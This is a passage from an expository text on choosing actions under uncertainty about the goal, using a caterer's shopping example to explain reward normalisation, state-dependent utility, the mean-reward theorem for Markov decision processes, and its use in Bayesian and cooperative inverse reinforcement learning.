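The differences between the caterer's rewards also have to be comparable across events. She has to justify treating the gap of 9 between lists B and C at a party as three times as important as the gap of 3 between them at a dinner. She doesn't have to decide whether a well-catered party is better than a well-catered dinner, because, as the comparison with regret showed, an amount that depends only on the goal does not affect the choice. For example, she could add 100 to every party reward and still buy list B.

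Multiplying the rewards under one goal can change which list is better. If she multiplies all party rewards by k, list C has an expected reward of 3.4 + 1.8k, while list B stays at 5.8 because its reward at a party is 0. List C is better once k exceeds 4/3. This is equivalent to the threshold of 0.25 for the probability of a party, because multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 4/3 gives odds of 1 to 3, which is a probability of 0.25.

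In general, if the rewards under each goal θ are multiplied by a positive number k(θ), then

Σ p(θ) k(θ) R(a, θ) = K Σ p′(θ) R(a, θ), where K = Σ p(θ) k(θ) and p′(θ) = p(θ) k(θ) / K.

The factor K is the same for every act, so changing the units affects the choice exactly as replacing the prior p with p′ would. An agent that chooses its units casually is therefore choosing its effective prior casually, even if it set its probabilities with great care.

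The best way to set the units is to find something worth the same under every goal. The caterer could use refunds. If a dinner client would want €30 back for getting list C instead of list B, and a party client would want €90 back for getting B instead of C, the gaps of 3 and 9 are in the right proportion, provided a euro is worth the same to both clients.

Moral philosophy has the most detailed discussion of what to do without such a common measure. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct could choose the act with the highest expected "choice-worthiness", averaging over theories as the caterer averages over events. But a theory that only ranks acts and gambles does not come with a unit. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that some pairs of theories can still be compared. For example, two versions of utilitarianism may agree about humans and differ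 only on whether animals count, so it is natural to give saving a human life the same value in both.

Other pairs are harder to compare. The book discusses an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden, in which an agent can increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion, but doing so would halve average happiness. Total happiness would double, so the change is good according to total utilitarianism but bad according to average utilitarianism. If one unit of total happiness counts the same as one unit of average happiness, the agent's probabilities hardly matter, because she should go ahead unless she is more than 99.99999999% confident in the average view.

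### Beliefs and values that choices cannot separate

An observer cannot work out an agent's prior and units by watching its choices when the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world. Karni and Schmeidler (1980) explain why in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*. Their examples are insurance for life, health and heirlooms, since money may be worth more or less to someone who has lost one of these. If the agent's choices satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, they determine a number for each outcome in each state, up to one common multiplier and a separate constant for each state. That number is the probability of the state times the utility of the outcome in that state, and the choices do not determine the two factors separately.

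For example, consider a second caterer who thinks the three events are equally likely but cares more about dinners.

| Shopping list | Dinner (1/3) | Reception (1/3) | Children's party (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 5.4 | 0 |
| C | 7.5 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| D | 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Each reward multiplied by its probability gives the same product for this caterer as for the original one, so the two always buy the same list. They still do after hearing a remark from the client, as long as they agree on how likely that remark is under each event, because Bayes' rule then multiplies both sets of products by the same numbers.

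Although the two caterers behave the same, the difference between them matters as soon as either the prior or the rewards change without the other. If the second caterer reads the records of the 50 clients and adopts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as her prior while keeping her own rewards, list A has an expected reward of 7.77 and list B 7.62, so she switches to list A. The original caterer already has those probabilities and stays with list B. The same problem can arise when an adviser infers rewards from someone's past choices under one assumed prior, then combines those rewards with better probabilities from another source.

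Savage's theory avoids the problem by assuming that an outcome is equally valuable in every state. Karni and Schmeidler instead have the agent rank hypothetical lotteries over pairs of a state and an outcome, with stated probabilities, in addition to choosing between ordinary acts. They describe a football fan who can say, before hearing the weather forecast, that he will go to the stadium only if the chance of rain is below 10%. He must also be able to compare watching in the stadium in the rain with watching at home in sunshine, even though nobody can offer him that choice.

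The original caterer might say that list C at a certain party is exactly as good as a 90% chance of list A at a dinner and a 10% chance of list A at a party. This fits rewards of 9, 10 and 0, respectively, and puts dinners and parties on one scale. Her ordinary and hypothetical rankings must agree whenever two options differ in only one state. The observer can then find her prior by dividing the products of probability and utility, inferred from her ordinary choices, by the utilities inferred from her hypothetical ones. At a party, replacing list A with list C adds 1.8 to the product and 9 to the utility, so her probability for a party is 1.8/9 = 0.2. Karni and Schmeidler prove that this method gives a unique prior if the agent cares about the outcome in every state.

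*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) uses a related method, in which the agent reports its preferences under a single hypothetical distribution over the states. According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), this method depends on an arbitrary choice of distribution and, unlike the method using lotteries over state-outcome pairs, does not guarantee a unique prior. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises the uniqueness result.

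The extra information consists of answers to hypothetical questions, which people may answer carelessly. Karni and Schmeidler concede that an actual choice of this kind is hard to imagine, but point out that some real behaviour comes close. Someone who cancels a flight in bad weather and travels by land changes his probability of dying, and that choice reveals something about how he values the states themselves.

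### Setting the units from the rewards themselves

If no outside comparison is available, an agent can try to derive the units from the rewards. *Range normalisation* rescales the rewards under each goal so that the best act gets 1 and the worst gets 0. *Variance normalisation* rescales them so that they have the same variance under every goal. Subtracting the mean as well is convenient and does not affect the choice.

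For the caterer, the ranges are 6 for a dinner, 5 for a reception and 9 for a party, and the standard deviations are about 2.4, 1.8 and 3.7.

| Shopping list | Original expected reward | After range normalisation | After variance normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.3 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| B | 5.8 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| C | 5.2 | 0.40 | −0.14 |
| D | 4.0 | 0.27 | −0.45 |

List B is the best choice each time. Both methods shrink the party rewards the most, because these are the most spread out. This has the same effect as keeping the original rewards and lowering the probability of a party from 0.2 to about 0.13.

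The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed range normalisation for moral theories and defended it as a principle of fair competition, like giving each voter one vote regardless of how strongly the voter feels. It depends only on the best and worst options, so listing an option twice does not affect it. Critics usually call it arbitrary. Amartya Sen, writing about comparisons between people, and Andrew Sepielli, writing about theories, both ask why the range should be equal rather than, say, the distance from the mean to one of the extremes.

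*Moral Uncertainty* gives an example in which equalising the theories' ranges works badly. Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that divides acts into permissible and forbidden, and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from saving ten billion lives to forcing ten billion people to live in agony. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. With equal ranges, lying is as bad under the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is under utilitarianism, so she must not lie. Variance normalisation gives the absolutist theory a smaller range, because nearly all acts fall at one end or the other of its scale, while most acts fall near the middle of the utilitarian scale.

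*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) gives two more formal arguments for variance normalization. Both are attempts to make precise the idea that theories with equal credence should have an "equal say".

One argument is geometric. With four options, a theory's values are the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space. Theories that give every option the same value have no influence on the choice, and they form a straight line. Another theory's influence is measured by its distance from this line. Euclidean distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's values, so equal influence means equal variance. If distance is instead the largest difference in any coordinate, the same argument supports range normalisation, and if it is the sum of the absolute differences, the argument supports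 equalising the average distance from the median. The authors accept that Euclidean distance is not obviously the right one, so this argument narrows down the candidates but is not enough to decide between them.

The other argument adapts the idea of voting power. It starts from complete uncertainty about how credence will be divided and measures a theory's power by how much the theory gains, by its own standards, when the agent becomes slightly more confident in it. Only variance normalisation makes this gain equal for all theories. If power instead depends only on how often a theory changes the decision, the argument supports a different method, based on the average difference between pairs of options. I find counting the size of the gain more natural, since an agent that maximises expected reward cares about how much is at stake, but this is a judgement, not a proof.

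Unlike the range, variance depends on how the agent counts its options. *Moral Uncertainty* gives an example in which two theories have equal variance over four options, but dividing one option into two equivalent versions raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2. The book solves this problem by giving each option a weight and dividing the weight along with the option. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, reports the objection that these weights are ad hoc, and notes that adding a duplicate option, rather than dividing an existing one, can still change the result.

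Both methods also depend on which options are available. Suppose a supplier offers the caterer a list of sweets and balloons, worth −10 at a dinner, −10 at a reception and 5 at a party. She would never buy it, but including it widens the spread of dinner and reception rewards so much that the party's effective probability rises from about 0.13 to about a third. Under either normalisation, she switches from list B to list C.

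One response is to set the scale across all the choices the agent might ever face. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer this, partly because normalising within each choice can lead an agent to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. *Moral Uncertainty*, which shares two of those authors, tentatively prefers to normalise within each choice, because hardly anyone could work out the variance over all possible options.

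Gustafsson shows that normalising within each choice can make an agent do worse by the standards of every theory it has credence in. An agent has credence 0.5 in each of two theories and is about to receive evidence that will raise its credence in one of them to, say, 0.6. It will then choose between a safe act, worth 4 under both theories, and a risky act, worth 5 under the theory the evidence favours and 1 under the other. With only two options, range and variance normalisation both treat the gain of 1 and the loss of 3 as equally large, so the agent always takes the risky act. This policy has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 under each theory, compared with 4 for always taking the safe act.

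Any fixed exchange rate between the theories would have prevented this. Taking the risk when the evidence favours the first theory makes sense only if a unit of the second theory is worth less than half a unit of the first. Taking it when the evidence favours the second makes sense only if that unit is worth more than two units of the first. An agent that sets its units once, even somewhat arbitrarily, avoids a loss that an agent resetting them for each choice can suffer. This doesn't show which rate is right. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a collaborator of MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord writes that their search for a principled method "in a certain sense" failed.

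### Checking how much the inputs matter

The caterer usually can't settle either the prior or the units exactly, so she should check whether plausible changes to them would change her choice. She can do this in four steps.

1. **Find where the choice changes.** She subtracts list B's rewards from those of each rival. List C is better if the probability of a party exceeds 0.25. List A earns 2 more at a dinner and 5 less at a reception, so it is better if a dinner is more than 2.5 times as likely as a reception. List D is never the best under any prior, because tossing a coin between lists B and C would earn more on average at every event.
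2. **Vary the prior and the units together.** Suppose she thinks the probability of a party could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, and that the party rewards might need multiplying by anything from 0.8 to 1.5. Multiplying the odds by the reward factor gives a range from 0.14 to 0.5. List C takes over at 1/3, so her choice is not secure.
3. **Compare the possible losses.** At the low end of both ranges, list B is ahead of list C by about 1.5. At the high end, list C is ahead by about 1.1. If she thought the two ends equally likely and had to choose now, she would still buy list B, and finding out which end was right would be worth about 0.56.
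4. **Check the individual rewards.** List B loses its lead over list A if its reward at a dinner falls from 8 to below 7, whereas list C's reward at a party would have to rise from 9 to above 12 to overtake list B. The dinner rating therefore deserves more of her attention.

A wrong prior lowers expected reward only if it leads to the wrong act. Suppose the caterer serves many clients, and the true frequencies are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.1. Her prior is wrong about every event, but list B is still the best choice, so she loses nothing. If the true frequencies are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, list C would average 6.2 per client and list B only 4.4, so she loses 1.8 per client by choosing list B. Each unit of probability moved to the party improves list C relative to list B by 12, so moving 0.2 improves it by 2.4. Subtracting list B's original lead of 0.6 leaves the loss of 1.8.

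Majumdar (2023), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Learning with Prior Information*, objects that the Bayes risk assumes the agent knows the true distribution from which nature draws the unknown. A follower of Savage would reply that the prior need only express the agent's own beliefs. But the caterer's average earnings over many clients depend on the actual frequencies, whatever she believes.

Majumdar proposes *prioritized risk*, which multiplies the risk under each goal by that goal's prior probability, then takes the largest product instead of the sum. With regret as the loss, the largest product is 1.8 for lists A and B, 2.5 for list C and 3.0 for list D. If the caterer buys list A or B, her regret is therefore at most 1.8 divided by the prior probability of the actual event, which is 3.6 for a dinner, 6 for a reception and 9 for a party. This guarantee holds even if her prior is wrong, but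 it is weakest for the events she considered unlikely. No list has a largest product below 1.8, so whichever one she buys, if her regret is low at the likely events, she risks high regret at an unlikely one.

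## Finding the best policy when the goal stays hidden until the end

When the caterer makes several choices in a row, the number of possible policies grows quickly. A Markov decision process with 20 states and 4 actions has 4²⁰ (about a trillion) policies that assign one action to each state. But if the caterer learns nothing about the goal until she has finished, she can average the reward functions and then solve one problem with a known reward.

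### A shopping trip with two stops

Suppose the caterer's local shop sells only lists C and D. For lists A and B she has to drive to a fish market stall, which is open with probability 0.8. If it is closed, she drives home, and by then the local shop has only list D left. As before, the client names the event after the last purchase. The caterer has four policies.

| Policy | Dinner (0.5) | Reception (0.3) | Party (0.2) | Expected reward |
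|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy C locally | 5 | 3 | 9 | 5.2 |
| Buy D locally | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Drive; buy A if the stall is open, otherwise D | 8.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 5.04 |
| Drive; buy B if the stall is open, otherwise D | 7.2 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 5.44 |

She can find the best policy without filling in this table by working backwards from the last choice. The mean rewards of the four lists are still 5.3, 5.8, 5.2 and 4.0. At an open stall she would buy list B, because 5.8 is more than 5.3. Driving is therefore worth 0.8 × 5.8 + 0.2 × 4.0 = 5.44, which is more than the 5.2 she would get from buying list C locally.

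### Why the mean reward is enough

The last policy in the table ends with list B 80% of the time and list D 20% of the time. Its value is therefore 0.8 R(B, θ) + 0.2 R(D, θ), whatever the event is. In general, let w(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy π takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less if there is a discount factor. The value of the policy under goal θ is

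V(π, θ) = Σ w(s, a) R(s, a, θ), where the sum runs over states and actions.

The weights w depend on the policy and the transition probabilities, but not on the goal. If we average over the prior and swap the order of the sums, we get

Σ p(θ) V(π, θ) = Σ w(s, a) [Σ p(θ) R(s, a, θ)].

The bracket is the mean reward for taking action a in state s, so the right-hand side is the value of π in an ordinary Markov decision process with this mean as its reward function. This holds for every policy, so the policy that is optimal for the mean reward also has the highest expected reward over the goals, and therefore the minimum Bayes risk.

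As with single acts, the policy with the highest expected reward also has the lowest expected regret. A caterer who knew the event would expect 8.8 for a dinner, 5.6 for a reception and 9 for a party, or 7.88 on average. The best policy's expected reward is 5.44, so its expected regret is 7.88 − 5.44 = 2.44.

Although the problem is formally a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), it is no harder to solve than an ordinary Markov decision process. With finitely many states and actions, and either a discount factor below 1 or a fixed end, an ordinary Markov decision process has an optimal policy that picks one action per state. The caterer therefore doesn't need to choose at random or remember how she reached a state.

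She must average each policy's rewards over the possible events and then choose the best policy, rather than choose the best policy for each event and average their values. Suppose the stall is open with probability only 0.6. Driving is then worth 0.6 × 5.8 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.08, so she should stay and buy list C. If she instead found the best value of driving for each event separately, she would get 7.6, 5.2 and 1.6, which average 5.68, and she would set off for the market. That average is too high because she would have to buy list A for a dinner and list B for a reception, and she won't know which it is when she gets there.

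### What the theorem assumes

The proof moved the weights w outside the average over goals, which requires that the agent's path does not depend on the goal. This condition can fail if news about the goal arrives while the agent is still acting. The caterer can respond to a closed stall without violating it, because the closure tells her nothing about the event. But if the stallholder knew the client and might reveal something about the event, a policy that used the remark would take different actions under different goals, and the best policy could not in general be found from a single mean reward. News that arrives before the first choice is not a problem, because she can average over goals using the posterior instead of the prior.

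The goal must also be independent of the transition probabilities. Suppose the stall is closed 40% of the time if the event is a dinner, because other caterers are buying fish for dinners on the same night, and is always open otherwise. The overall probability that it is open is still 0.8. But driving for list B is now worth 6.4 for a dinner, 6 for a reception and 0 for a party, or 5.0 on average, so buying list C locally is better. If she combined the mean reward with the average transition probabilities, she would still get 5.44 and go to the market. For a similar reason, the caterer's actions must not influence the goal, as they did when her shopping swayed an undecided client.

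Finally, the rewards must add up over time. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) gives the example of an agent that collects gold coins in a maze and whose utility is the logarithm of the number it has when it leaves. Suppose instead that gold and silver coins are equally likely to be the kind that counts. One route yields 20 gold coins and 1 silver coin, and another yields 6 of each. The first has the higher average number of coins that count, 10.5 against 6, but the second has the higher expected logarithm, 1.79 against 1.50. The agent can still average the utilities of complete routes, but it cannot average the coins first and then take the logarithm.

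Uncertainty about transition probabilities needs more care than uncertainty about rewards, because value is linear in rewards but not in transition probabilities. Suppose a machine earns 1 a day until it breaks, and its chance of surviving each day is either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal probability. Its expected earnings are 2 in the first case and 10 in the second, which average to 6. A machine with the average survival chance of 0.7 would be expected to earn only about 3.3.

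### From many goals to one problem

When the conditions hold, the agent can find the best policy in three steps.

1. List the possible goals with their probabilities, or draw a sample of goals if there are too many to list.
2. For each state and action, average the rewards over the goals.
3. Solve the Markov decision process with this mean reward by any standard method.

The work in the last step does not grow with the number of goals. The mean reward does not depend on the transition probabilities, so when these change, the agent can keep the same mean reward and solve for the best policy again. The caterer would do this if she heard that the stall now opens only 60% of the time.

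Sampling error matters when two policies have similar expected rewards. Driving for list B is better than buying list C by 2.2 for a dinner and 2.6 for a reception, but worse by 8.2 for a party. Its average advantage is 0.24, with a standard deviation of about 4.2 from one event to the next. With 100 sampled events, the caterer would pick the wrong policy more than a quarter of the time, and with 1,000, about 4% of the time. She doesn't need to sample because she can list all three possible events, but an agent with a continuum of possible reward functions does.

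### The theorem in work on learning from demonstrations

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proves a version of this theorem for an agent that watches an expert. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's reward function from their behaviour. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so Ramachandran and Amir put a prior on them and update it. They assume that the expert is more likely to choose better actions, with probability proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the value of taking an action and acting optimally afterwards, and α measures the learner's confidence in the expert. After the demonstration, the learner acts without getting any more evidence, so its best policy is the one that is optimal for the posterior mean reward.

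To estimate that mean, they use a random walk over a grid of possible reward functions, designed to spend more time at those with higher posterior probability, and average the reward functions it visits. Computing the posterior probability of a reward function requires its optimal policy. To save time, the algorithm keeps its last policy until that policy is no longer optimal. Finding a new one then usually takes only a few steps.

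*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same result in an assistance game, where only the human knows the reward function. The human can demonstrate in a learning phase, and the robot then acts alone in a deployment phase. In the paper's example, the human and the robot make paperclips and staples. The reward for p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q, and the robot starts with a uniform prior on θ between 0 and 1. The human can make two items, while the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

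Suppose the human makes two staples exactly when θ is below 1/3. If the robot sees two staples, its posterior over θ is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Making 90 staples then has an expected reward of 90 × 5/6 = 75, compared with 50 for making some of each and 15 for making 90 paperclips, so the robot makes staples.

A human who expects the robot to act on the mean has a reason to choose her demonstration differently. If θ is 0.49, staples are slightly more valuable than paperclips, and a human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expected this behaviour would conclude that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she earns only 1, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. She should do this whenever 1 + 50 exceeds 92(1 − θ), which gives the threshold of θ = 41/92 that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues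 report (and, by symmetry, 51/92 at the other end).

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the theorem to decide which demonstrations to ask for. For each environment available to the expert, they compute the expected regret of the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward. By linearity, no other policy has lower expected regret, so if it is high, the learner's current beliefs are inadequate for that environment, and they ask the expert for a demonstration there. If the expected regret is 0 in every environment, the mean reward already gives an optimal policy in all of them, and the learner can stop even if it is still unsure of the reward function.

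In one experiment, an expert walked through a maze with three goal squares while avoiding lava. A learner that watched the expert repeatedly in the same maze found only the nearest goal. When the learner moved obstacles between rounds to maximize regret, it found all three goals after two demonstrations in each of three mazes.

Averaging is less suitable when different demonstrations serve different goals. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf point out that finding one policy for the whole distribution of rewards ignores the differences between tasks. They estimate a separate reward function for each task and use the other tasks to improve the prior. A caterer with notes on 50 past clients could use them all to form a prior for a new client, but for a returning client she should start from what she knows about that client.

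### How to combine regret across starting states

Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem too strongly. They compute a policy's regret from every possible starting state and combine the regrets with a *p-norm*, which raises each one to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root. The norm is the sum when p = 1 and the Euclidean length when p = 2, and it approaches the largest regret as p grows. They claim that the policy that is optimal for the mean reward minimises the expected norm for every p.

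The proof shows that this policy has the lowest expected regret from each starting state separately. That is enough for p = 1, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. For larger p, the expected norm also depends on whether the regrets from different states occur under the same goal, which the proof doesn't cover.

The caterer's numbers give a counterexample. Suppose she might be in a northern town, where the shop sells lists A and B, or in a southern town, where it sells B and C. List B has the higher mean reward in both towns. We can compare always buying B with buying B in the north and C in the south.

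| Policy | Regret at a dinner (north, south) | Regret at a reception (north, south) | Regret at a party (north, south) | Expected norm, p = 1 | Expected norm, p = 2 | Expected largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, B | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 9 | 2.8 | 2.80 | 2.8 |
| B, C | 2, 3 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 | 3.4 | 2.70 | 2.4 |

By the theorem, always buying list B is best for p = 1. But the other policy is better for p = 2 and for the largest regret, because two of its regrets occur together at a dinner. When regrets of 2 and 3 occur under the same goal, a norm with p above 1 counts them as less than 5.

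The error is unlikely to have affected much later work. Ramachandran and Amir themselves measured policy loss with p = 1 in their experiments, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf add up the regrets over states, and Kleine Buening and colleagues average over a distribution of starting states. The linearity argument applies in all three cases. An agent that starts in one known state doesn't have to combine regrets across states.

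### Averaging goals is not averaging rewards

A more common mistake is to average a number that describes the goal and treat the average as the goal. Suppose a target is at −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the agent must choose where to aim before it finds out which. The average position is 0. If the loss is the squared distance from the target, aiming at 0 is best, with an expected loss of 1, compared with 2 for aiming at −1 or +1. But if the agent earns 1 for landing within 0.5 of the target and nothing otherwise, aiming at 0 always earns nothing, while aiming at −1 or +1 earns 0.5 on average.

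The mean reward function gives the right answer in both cases. For the near hit, it has two plateaus of height 0.5, one around each target, whereas the reward function for the average target has a single plateau around 0, where neither real target is. The squared distance works because of its algebra. Expanding −(x − θ)² gives −x² + 2xθ − θ². The last term depends only on the goal, so it cannot affect the choice, and the rest is linear in θ. In general, an agent can safely replace θ by its mean if the reward has the form

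R(a, θ) = f(a) + g(a) θ + h(θ).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that the robot should maximise the mean reward function, but their theorem is stated for the mean θ, with no assumption about how the reward depends on θ. The two are equivalent in the office-supplies example because θp + (1 − θ)q is linear in θ. They would differ if θ were the position of a target and the robot earned a reward only for landing close to it.

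Whether the reward is linear depends on how the agent describes the goal. If the caterer codes a dinner as 1, a reception as 2 and a party as 3, the average goal is 1.7, which doesn't help her decide what to buy. If she instead uses three numbers, with a 1 for the actual event and 0 for the others, the reward of a list is linear in those numbers. Their averages are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward of a list for this average goal equals its average reward over the three events.

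### An objection to the posterior mean

Even when the learner averages the rewards correctly, the resulting policy can contradict the demonstration it learned from. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published four years after Ramachandran and Amir's paper, Choi and Kim argued against using the posterior mean for this reason. The mean is taken over every reward function, including infinitely many under which the expert's behaviour would have been a mistake. They recommend using the single most probable reward function, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* repeats the objection.

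Choi and Kim's example is a chain of five states, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the left end. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expert tries to move right in every state, and the learner sees all of these choices. Even when the prior is centred on the true rewards, the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean takes the returning action in the first state. With a uniform prior, it does so in the first two states. In both cases, the policy based on the MAP estimate matches the expert's.

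Another comparison of the methods used grids where an agent moves in four directions and the reward depends on the region it is in. The learner saw ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. The table gives the value lost by following the learned policy instead of the expert's, averaged over ten sets of demonstrations.

| Grid | Reward parameters | Posterior mean, true prior | MAP, true prior | Posterior mean, uniform prior | MAP, uniform prior |
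|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24 | 36 | 2.21 | 0.16 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 24 × 24 | 144 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 32 × 32 | 64 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 32 × 32 | 256 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 2.24 | 1.34 |

The MAP estimate did better in seven of the eight comparisons, though often by a small margin. With the uniform prior, the posterior mean was closer to the true reward parameters on all four problems, yet it gave the worse policy on three of them.

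These results are consistent with the theorem, because disagreeing with the expert is not always a mistake. Suppose another caterer, who knew the event, bought list A, but she picks the best list only 30% of the time and otherwise picks each of the other three with equal probability. The posterior probability is then about 0.56 for a dinner, 0.26 for a reception and 0.18 for a party. List B has an expected reward of 6.1 and list A 5.9, so our caterer should buy list B. She should copy the other caterer only if the other caterer picks the best list more than a third of the time. If our caterer considered only the most probable event, she would buy list A even on evidence this weak.

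The disagreement can arise only if the learner believes that the expert might be wrong. Choi and Kim show that the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal are exactly those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Any average of such reward functions also satisfies the inequalities, so if the learner were certain that the expert's policy was optimal, and had seen all of it, the policy would also be optimal for the posterior mean.

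In Choi and Kim's experiments the expert acted optimally, but the learner's model allowed for mistakes. The learner therefore gave the demonstrations too little weight, and the posterior mean may be more sensitive to this than the MAP estimate. The theorem guarantees the lowest average loss over reward functions drawn from the learner's posterior, so the guarantee has little bearing on actual performance if the posterior is wrong. The learner also had to estimate the posterior mean by sampling, which adds error. The experiments are a good reason to check the model of the expert, and perhaps to use the MAP estimate when that model is doubtful, but they give no reason to prefer the MAP estimate when the posterior is accurate. Ramachandran and Amir had already warned that the posterior typically has several peaks, so the highest one may represent it poorly.

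### Rewards that the agent never sees

The caterer finds out in the end how well she did, but some agents never do. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives the example of a donor in Dominica who pays to save someone's life in Africa and usually cannot see the result. One way to handle such a case is to replace the unseen reward at each step with its expected value given everything the agent has observed so far. Kosoy shows that this replacement leaves each policy's expected utility unchanged, so the best policy stays the same.

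If the observations give no information about the goal, the replacement reward function is just the mean reward. Otherwise, it depends on the agent's whole history. It is still correct, but Kosoy notes that its added complexity may make the problem much harder to solve with a general-purpose learning algorithm.

The replacement does change regret. In Kosoy's example, one action leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0. The agent considers each action equally likely to be the good one, and it sees the same thing whatever happens. The starting state is worth 0.5. After the replacement, every step is worth 0.5, so with a discount factor of 0.9 every policy has a value of 5. An agent that knew which action was good would get 0.5 at the first step and 1 from then on, for a discounted total of 9.5. The true expected regret is therefore 4.5. Calculated from the replacement rewards,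 it is 0, because the informed agent also earns 0.5 at every step.

The same would happen to the caterer if she replaced each list's rewards with their mean, writing 5.8 in every column for list B. She would still choose list B, but she would conclude from the table that learning the event was worth nothing, when it is worth 2.8. She can choose a policy using mean rewards, but she needs the separate reward functions to work out the value of information.

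Kosoy's own solution keeps the unseen reward but requires it to be the same in any two states that no experiment could tell apart, which rules out the example above. Kosoy proves that for every such reward function (with a technical continuity condition), the agent can carry out some experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of the reward. The experiment may use a lot of resources, and it may spoil what the agent wanted to measure.

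### Writing for a reader whose needs are ambiguous

*Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) applies the averaging rule to text written by language models. When a student makes a mistake in mathematics, good teachers disagree about whether to ask a question, give a hint or explain the step. Here the teaching strategy is the hidden goal. A small model estimates the probability of each strategy from the conversation, a second model writes 32 possible replies, and a third rates each reply under each strategy. The system sends the reply with the highest average rating, weighting each strategy by its probability. Since it makes one choice from a list, it can compute the averages directly, as the caterer does with her four shopping lists.

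The strategy predictor matched the human teacher only 47.3% of the time. Under a separate scoring model, the chosen replies still averaged 0.892, compared with 0.858 for the writing model's replies without selection, and won 54.3% of direct comparisons. Choosing the reply with the highest worst-case rating lowered the score to 0.809. The list of plausible strategies often included giving away the answer and making a generic remark. Replies tend to rate worst under those two, so the worst-case rule selected replies that suited them.

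Daheim and Gurevych used the same method to write reviews of scientific papers, with the score that a paper deserves as the unknown goal. The averaging rule improved the reviews on all four qualities they measured, for each of three language models. It is less clear whether averaging over the unknown score caused the improvement, because the baseline was a single review, whereas the rule could choose among 64. Some of the gain may come simply from having a choice. When they replaced the score predictor with a more accurate one based on human reviews (58.6% correct rather than 32.6% on one of the two data sets), the quality of the selected reviews did not change significantly. That would make sense if the same few reviews rated highest whatever the score, in which case the system would gain little from knowing the score.

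## Choosing the first move when the goal will be revealed in time

So far, the caterer's client has named the event too late to affect her purchases. Suppose now that the client will name it this afternoon, and the caterer can put off her shopping until then. Waiting lowers her reward by 1 whatever the event is, because she will have less time to cook, but she can still buy any of the four lists once she knows the event.

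| Plan | Dinner (0.5) | Reception (0.3) | Party (0.2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy list B now | 8 | 6 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Wait, then buy the best list for the event | 9 | 5 | 8 | 7.6 |
| Wait, then buy list B whatever the client says | 7 | 5 | −1 | 4.8 |

Waiting is better by 1.8, which is the value of perfect information, 2.8, minus the cost of 1. A caterer who planned with the mean reward would rate list B at 5.8 both before and after the call, conclude that waiting is worth at most 5.8 − 1 = 4.8, and buy list B immediately. The figure of 4.8 is correct only for the last plan in the table, in which she ignores what the client tells her. The mean-reward theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the agent's path does not depend on the goal.

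The caterer who waits for the client's call still maximises expected reward, and so minimises Bayes risk, but she now chooses among plans that depend on what the client says.

In general, suppose that a first move m costs c(m) and leaves open a set of later acts M(m). If the agent learns the goal before choosing from this set, then

value of m = Σ p(θ) max R(a, θ) − c(m), where the maximum is over the acts a in M(m).

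As before, the first term is at least the expected reward of the best single act in M(m). Planning with the mean reward therefore never overrates a first move. The rating is correct if the move leaves only one act open, but it may be too low if the move leaves several, so any errors favour committing early.

The client might also fail to call before the shops close. If she calls in time with probability r, and the caterer otherwise buys list B at the last minute, waiting is worth 8.6r + 5.8(1 − r) − 1 = 4.8 + 2.8r. This exceeds 5.8 when r is above about 0.36, so the caterer should sometimes wait even when the client probably won't call in time.

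### News that settles only part of the question

Suppose the client will answer only one yes-or-no question. The caterer updates her probabilities after the answer and buys the list with the highest expected reward. The table does not include any loss from waiting.

| Question | If yes | If no | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a party? | List C, 9 | List B, 7.25 | 7.6 |
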